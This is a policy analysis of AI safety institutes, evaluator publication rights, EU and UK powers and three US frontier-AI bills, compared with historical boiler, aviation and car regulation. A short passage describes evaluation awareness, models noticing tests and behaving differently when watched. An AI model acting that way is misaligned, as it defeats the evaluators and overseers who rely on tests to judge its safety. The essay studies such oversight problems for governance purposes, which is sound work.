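Private evaluators don't need the White House's permission to publish, but companies have some control over what the evaluators can reveal. The table compares the private evaluators' arrangements with two government ones.

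| Tests or investigations | Control over what is released |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays |
| US classified cyber tests | The NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers |
| NTSB accident investigations | The board publishes its own findings |

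METR's November assessment is a good test of the first arrangement. METR was able to criticise its host, saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI research was speeding up. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

Anthropic may well have been right about that, since publishing instructions for accelerating AI progress would be unhelpful if the worry is that progress is accelerating dangerously. But readers then have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it. A government institute could reduce this problem by reading the unredacted version and saying publicly whether it supports the conclusion. METR's experience is not typical, because Anthropic gives its other outside evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

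OpenAI's right to ask for a delay sounds weaker than a right to redact because an assessor could refuse, but one that hopes to keep its access may be reluctant to do so. A month's delay makes little difference to a study of long-term trends, but it could make a warning about a model's safeguards useless to people deciding whether to adopt that model.

### Turning findings into best practice

UK AISI has begun work on the third step, a rule that someone can check, without asking for the power to impose one. Its programme follows a speech at the United Nations on 22 September, in which the Prime Minister committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, describes how the institute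 plans to contribute.

UK AISI argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially as dangers now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. It wants to work with developers on better technical practices, which "could later inform formal technical standards", but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". UK AISI published the post a day after the news that it would regain access, when asking for compulsory powers would have been awkward. Still, the institute has said since 2023 that it is not a regulator, so the dispute probably does not explain its position.

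Writing down good practice can make later regulation much faster, as the American government's car-buying standards did for the first rules under the 1966 Act. If Parliament decides to regulate frontier AI after an accident, it would do better to start from a tested set of practices than from nothing.

Until then, companies can adopt the cheap recommendations and ignore the expensive ones, much as carmakers improved door locks long before they made seat belts standard. UK AISI's programme will be more convincing if it persuades a company to accept a real commercial disadvantage, such as a delayed release.

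Public contracts could give some of these practices more force without a general law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS, the national accreditation body, certify firms able to do the tests. Like the car-buying standards, this would influence companies that want government business, but a company could still sell an untested model to other customers.

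### Binding powers in Europe and proposals in Britain

The EU's AI Office already has most of the powers that UK AISI lacks. It can obtain documents and access to general-purpose models, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate them. A scientific panel can alert it to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. Under the AI Act, the Commission can then require changes and, if necessary, make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

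On paper, this covers all four steps, and the panel gives scientists outside the office a way to raise an alarm. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, too short a time to show whether it will use them well. Its scientists would also need to understand a model well enough to defend a withdrawal order against a company with far more technical staff.

Britain has no comparable law. The House of Commons committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory right of access, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to halt a release. It also wants stronger safeguards for "irreversible release". This is a particular problem with open-weight models because nobody can recall every copy once people have downloaded them. Its proposals include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

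The committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, should decide what level of risk is acceptable. This division of work is sensible because UK AISI can measure how often a model's safeguards fail, but its scientists have no special authority to decide how many failures the public should tolerate.

### The American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

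| Proposal | Main backer or status | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

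The FRONTIER Act would let officials block a dangerous model without first setting a binding safety standard. This would help in an emergency, when a model does something nobody had thought to prohibit. But it could leave companies unsure what officials will accept, and give officials little protection against pressure to approve a particular product. Inspectors under the Steamboat Act of 1838 faced a similar problem because they had no criteria to apply.

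The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would force the government to set a pass mark, which tests such as Zero Energy lack. Officials could start with tests of safeguards, but they would still need to judge dangers that are harder to measure.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most access. It would make something like METR's arrangement at Anthropic mandatory and let officials require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given that two models solved UK AISI's hardest cyber test the first time it was used.

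None of the three proposals is law, and because the current Congress is about to end, supporters will almost certainly have to try again in the next one. All three would place the regulator in the department that oversees the existing AI centre, so they would need to protect the regulator from the interference that critics fear there.

### Stopping a model without a clear rule

The US government can already force a model off the market in some circumstances. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disabled both models for all its customers. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls the government's action a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

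This was enforcement, the last of the four steps, without a published test result or a safety standard that other companies could follow. The government may have had good secret evidence, but other developers could learn little about making their own models safer, and they might reasonably wonder how voluntary the government's testing scheme is.

### The case for keeping institutes advisory

Companies may tell an adviser things they would hide from a regulator. Aviation offers some support for this, as early investigators relied on witnesses who spoke in confidence. UK AISI has also found vulnerabilities before release, which shows that companies will let a body with no power over them look for embarrassing faults.

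But industry does not always trust investigators who lack regulatory power. Steamboat owners refused to talk to such investigators because they saw official questions as a first step towards restrictions. AI companies could refuse for the same reason, especially now that Congress is considering bills that would let officials block a release.

Advice can also change practice quickly. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says UK AISI's findings feed into its daily contact with companies, strengthen safeguards and help companies decide what to release. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the government that funds the institute. It would be more persuasive with a published count of the UK AISI recommendations that companies accepted, rejected or ignored, like the count the NTSB keeps.

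Advisory bodies do not always get faster results, though. The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, has been asking for better traffic displays for years, whereas in 1930 the Aeronautics Branch, which wrote its own rules, acted on the Maddux crash within weeks.

An advisory institute may find it easier to recruit than one with regulatory powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI has attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Some of them probably accept the lower salary to do original research on new models, and might not want to spend their time on routine inspections or preparing evidence for a court. This is mostly a guess, since nobody has compared recruitment at similar institutes with and without powers. CAISI lost two directors within a few months even though it had no regulatory duties.

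Industry support is weaker evidence. In June, OpenAI called on the government to strengthen CAISI, which suggests that it values competent outside testing. But a company also has reason to prefer a tester that cannot delay its products.

### The case for legal powers

The Commons committee's basic argument for legal powers is that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that an institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about safety. The September dispute confirmed that access before release is not guaranteed. Voluntary access can work for three years and still fail in the month a particularly dangerous model is due for release.

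The case for giving an AI institute the power to obtain evidence is stronger than the case for letting it make rules. The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it cannot require the FAA to follow its advice. An AI institute with similar powers could demand a model, its test records and access to the people who built it, while a separate regulator decided what companies had to do. The institute would then not depend on companies' goodwill, and it would not have to defend its own rules after an accident.

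Such a power might make some companies less forthcoming, because their lawyers could tell staff to hand over only what the law required. But an institute can have both voluntary and compulsory access, and a company is more likely to cooperate early if it knows that refusing would only delay access. Keeping the institute's findings out of lawsuits, as the 1934 aviation law did for crash investigators' findings, might also help.

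Combining the institute with a regulator would make it easier to act on a finding, as the 1930 aviation rule shows. It would also bring back the problem that led Congress to create the Air Safety Board. If a regulator approved a model that was later used in an attack on a hospital, its investigators might be slow to conclude that the approval test was poor. A separate institute could more freely criticize the test if it had its own budget and could publish without the regulator's consent.

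CAISI needed a legal duty to publish at least as much as it needed a legal right to test. Its main problem in June was that its own government told it to stop publishing, and legal powers over companies would not have solved that. They might even have made it worse, because a centre that could demand more confidential information from companies would have had more findings for the government to suppress.

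Congress would have to write that duty carefully, or an institute could publish only statistics, as the Commerce Department once did with air crashes. A law for an AI institute could require a separate report on each model it tests, with the main results and any disagreement with the developer. It could also set a deadline and require the institute to give Congress the full report whenever it withholds something from the public.

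## How far the historical comparison holds

A lesson from steamboats applies to AI only if the two are alike in the ways that made the lesson true. The hydrostatic test, for example, worked because water pressure strains boiler iron in the same way as steam pressure. Anyone applying a lesson from one technology to another needs to say which features the lesson depends on and check that the second technology has them.

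*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz concludes that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ considerably. For instance, a failed policy can serve as a warning, and a bold old proposal can widen the range of options people consider. That is fair, but predicting that studying AI now will make it safer later requires a closer resemblance. We also cannot observe what would have happened without a particular inquiry.

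### Two earlier comparisons

*High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992) compared exploding boilers with the software that was starting to control aircraft, medical machines and nuclear plants. Engines had improved faster than boilers, just as computer hardware had improved faster than methods for writing reliable software. Engineers had added safety valves and fusible plugs without understanding why boilers exploded, and the explosions continued. Owners and operators got most of the blame, and designers very little. Leveson saw software engineers repeating these mistakes. She wanted them to test their methods scientifically and raise their own standards before governments imposed standards on them.

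One of her examples shows how a comparison can mislead. Aircraft makers used a technique in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. They had borrowed it from hardware, where spare parts protect against random failures. But software fails because of mistakes in its design, and experiments cast doubt on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

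The weakest step in Leveson's argument is that safety had to wait for science. In the full text (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), she credits the 1852 Act with correcting the problems with steamboat boilers, but she also writes that engineers did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after the middle of the century. Inspectors therefore made boats safer before the science was complete.

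Legal critics have also used old safety laws to find fault with S.B. 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess the models' risks and be able to shut them down completely, but it left important details to a state agency and a new board. The critics compare this with the 1838 steamboat law, which required inspectors to check that boilers were safe without defining "safe".

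The comparison also draws on the later steamboat laws. The 1852 Act was more specific, but local officials enforced it unevenly. In 1865 the Sultana exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers, killing an estimated 1,700 or more people. Congress put inspection under stronger central control in 1871.

The critics' other examples are the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 and Britain's "Red Flag" Act of 1865. The food and drug law required honest ingredient labels but let sellers claim that a useless medicine cured cancer. S.B. 1047 would also have regulated by ingredients, covering a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, whatever the model could do. The Red Flag Act required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and set a speed limit of 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns. Parliament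 had steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but the Act also held back much lighter cars until 1896.

The critics conclude from these cases that AI rules should be specific, adaptable, informed by experts and centrally enforced. But specificity and adaptability conflict. The 1838 Act was too vague and the Red Flag Act was too rigid, and the comparison doesn't show how specific a law should be. The cost threshold in S.B. 1047 was among its most specific provisions and would have become less effective over time. Projections from 2024 put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $155 million then and $31 million by 2029, so the bill would have covered fewer and fewer models of that size.

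Whether a rule specifies a result or a method may matter more. The hydrostatic test required a result that any sound boiler could achieve, while the Red Flag Act dictated how people had to drive.

### The cases people remember

Both comparisons rely mostly on famous laws, which creates a selection problem. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes examined three well-known political studies that had chosen their cases by outcome. When she tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed each time.

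The American boiler, aviation, car and reactor cases may be a biased sample, because they are well known partly for the regulation that followed. If governments eventually regulated a quarter of dangerous technologies, whether or not anyone investigated them first, five out of 20 investigated technologies would end up with rules. A writer who collected only those five would see research followed by regulation every time, and could not tell that the research had made no difference.

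Boilers offer a way to check, because several countries faced the same danger and responded differently.

| Boilers | Expert or official inquiry | Accidents at home first? | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Academy of Sciences, 1823 | No | From 1823 |
| British, in industry | Parliament, five times from 1817 to 1870 | Yes | 1902 |
| American, on steamboats | Franklin Institute, 1831–36 | Yes | 1838 and 1852 |
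| American, in factories | None specifically for them | Yes | None in the 1800s |

Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, explains how France came to act so early. In 1823 it had only about 200 steam engines. The interior minister had heard about explosions in Britain and America and decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists objected, so the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a compromise. A commission that included the scientists Laplace and Ampère proposed a safety valve out of the workers' reach and two plates of fusible alloy. By 1828 the rules also contained a formula for the thickness of a boiler's walls:

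t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

where t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d is the diameter in centimetres and n is the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler a metre across, working at five atmospheres, needed walls 10.2 millimetres thick.

The academicians had no practical experience with safety valves, and their inexperience was evident. Manufacturers in Mulhouse complained that nobody could check whether a locked-away valve had stuck. The plates also had the fault that Bache later found in Philadelphia.

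Britain studied boiler explosions more often but did less about them. A parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, but a bill on steamboat boilers failed that year, and Parliament did not regulate them until 1852. Industrialists made three arguments that AI companies could also make today: that the technology was changing too fast for fixed rules, that they understood it better than scientists did, and that explosions already cost them enough to make them careful.

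Fressoz thinks timing explains much of the difference. Britain already had thousands of boilers in 1817, so applying a new standard to all of them would have been impractical, and exempting the old ones would have been unfair to anyone buying a new one. This supports early action on AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that early design choices will affect how hard AI is to govern later.

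But early rules did not make French boilers much safer than British ones. In the 1860s both countries had about six explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers. British boilers that insurance companies inspected had about two. The insurers' engineers visited five times a year and looked inside the boiler on one of those visits, while French officials visited once a year and looked only at the outside. Insurers may have attracted the more careful owners, so their inspections may not explain the whole gap. The British figures are also rough, because nobody had counted the country's boilers.

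From 1882 to 1892 the rate was 4.8 in France, 4.9 in Britain and 20 in the United States, where only steamboats had to meet safety standards. This comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation, since many American boilers were cheap machines in remote sawmills.

Fressoz concludes that the French standards set a minimum level of safety and probably did not hold back innovation, and may even have encouraged it. The French formula required very thick walls for large boilers. The engineer Julien Belleville avoided this by heating the water in narrow tubes, a design the Royal Navy later bought. Boiler safety also depended on maintenance, political pressure and workers' power to refuse dangerous orders, not just on state standards or private insurance.

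Fressoz also points out a drawback of the French approach: its standards made it legal to put dangerous equipment in the middle of cities. An official AI certificate could have a similar effect if people allowed a system into a hospital or a power station because it had passed a test, when they might otherwise have kept it out.

Britain's repeated inquiries suggest that study can also substitute for action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that calls for more evidence helped delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels, but still argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. An inquiry is less likely to become a delaying tactic if the government says in advance what finding would lead it to act.

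### Whether research or disaster produced the rules

Political scientists use the term "focusing event", which John Kingdon introduced in 1984, for a sudden disaster that draws attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises Kingdon's theory that a chance to change policy arises when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics come together. A disaster can make people recognise the problem, but somebody still has to have a solution.

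Many disasters change very little. School shootings get a lot of attention in the United States but do not often lead to new policy, whereas the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a disaster will lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues add that a new law does not prove that a government has learned anything. The 1838 steamboat law, which followed the Moselle explosion, is a good example.

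In 1852 Congress again acted after a disaster, passing the second Act 33 days after the wreck of the steamboat Henry Clay killed at least 70 people on the Hudson River. It could hardly have worked out detailed boiler rules in that time, but engineers had been helping to revise the law since 1850. The research on car injuries was likewise ready when the scandal over General Motors' detectives broke in 1966.

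In the American cases, disasters and scandals created the demand for rules, and research supplied some of their content. Other content predated the research, such as the hydrostatic test, which was an older French practice. In France, explosions abroad and a quarrel between Parisian industrialists and their neighbours were enough to create the demand without a disaster at home.

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, which applies Kingdon's theory to AI, argues that groups with proposals ready before a crisis have far more influence over the laws that follow it. An AI safety institute could be one of these groups, and so could a company that wants a weak law.

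### Speed, copying and the size of accidents

AI changes much faster than boilers did. The Franklin Institute could spend six years on its experiments because boilers changed little in that time. An AI institute that took six years would be reporting on models that hardly anyone still used. This makes the boiler research a poor guide to how an AI institute should work. It also makes an early start more important, because there will be less time to study a danger once it appears.

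Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, goes further and argues that governments could permanently lose the ability to restrain AI as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and companies release dangerous models, and that they might not notice when this had happened. Britain never reached that point with boilers, which became harder to regulate once there were thousands but were still brought under regulation in 1902. If Barnett is right, a government that waits as Britain did may find that it can no longer restrain AI.

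Barnett is worried largely because software can be copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread easily once somebody releases their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A boilermaker who discovered a fault could find the boilers, but a developer may be unable to find every copy of a released model. Copying does help testers, though. Every steamboat boiler needed its own test because each had its own flaws, but identical copies of a model have the same weights, so testers can learn something about all of them from one good test, ideally run before the copies spread.

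The size of AI accidents is harder to predict than that of steamboat explosions. Steamboat investigators had many failures to learn from, with 233 explosions between 1816 and 1848 by one official estimate. Leveson saw in 1992 that computers differed from steam engines in this respect, because they were starting to control systems in which even a few accidents might be disastrous. If the first serious AI accident could be very large, learning from accidents is a bad plan, and the reactor studies are a better guide than the boiler experiments.

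Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, worries about the opposite, that harm from AI may become increasingly common without any single event large enough to force a response. Car crashes were like this for decades. Jones (2018), in *A Fire Code for Software?*, an email to other engineers about Leveson's article, remarks that 200 deaths or permanent injuries a year go unnoticed unless they all happen at once. If AI harm follows this pattern, an institute would have to count scattered injuries that nobody had added up, as Cornell's researchers did.

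Some incidents may draw attention without killing anyone. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes how the leaders of a House subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing after an incident in the company's testing environments. On the same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data. DeLeo and colleagues' work suggests that such attention can fade before it produces a law.

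*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that even a serious accident would not slow a race between AI developers. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a company and losing it is worth 0. If a disaster would reduce both values by 5 whoever wins, winning is worth 5 and losing −5, so winning is still better by 10. But if the winner alone had to pay 12 for the damage, winning would be worth −2, which is worse than losing.

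In the model, a disaster hurts both companies equally, which may not be true if customers abandon the one responsible. But its conclusion fits steamboat history fairly well. Owners kept racing after terrible explosions, and explosions fell sharply only after Congress changed the rules.

### General use, testing and expertise

Steam, like AI, was a general-purpose technology, although critics of historical comparisons often cite AI's generality as a difference. Steam powered boats, mills, locomotives and threshing machines. Congress regulated the boats but not the other boilers, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States, compared with 14 in Britain. A law that covers AI in only one industry could leave a similar gap.

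No single test covers the different dangers of an AI model, which weakens the comparison with boilers. The same hydrostatic test worked for a boiler in a boat or a mill because the danger in both was that the iron would give way.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, weakens the comparison more. A steamboat owner could tidy up before an inspection, and an engineer could tie down a safety guard afterwards, but the boiler could not behave differently because an inspector was there. The older cases offer no ready solution for tests of how a model tends to behave. The problem is also a reason to start early, because comparing a model's behaviour with and without signs of a test may get harder as models become better at noticing those signs.

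The remaining difference is that AI companies hold most of the expertise. British industrialists said the same of themselves and steam, and even members of the Royal Society admitted to Parliament that they lacked practical knowledge. The Franklin Institute overcame this problem by building its own boilers, but an institute with a budget like the American centre's could not train its own frontier model.

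The British boiler insurers suggest another way for outsiders to gain expertise. Their engineers examined thousands of boilers belonging to many owners, and learned how corrosion developed and when to recommend repairs. An AI institute that tests models from every major developer could learn which weaknesses the models share, which a company that sees only its own models cannot easily do. The insurers had access to the boilers because owners wanted insurance, and an AI institute would need access at least as dependable.
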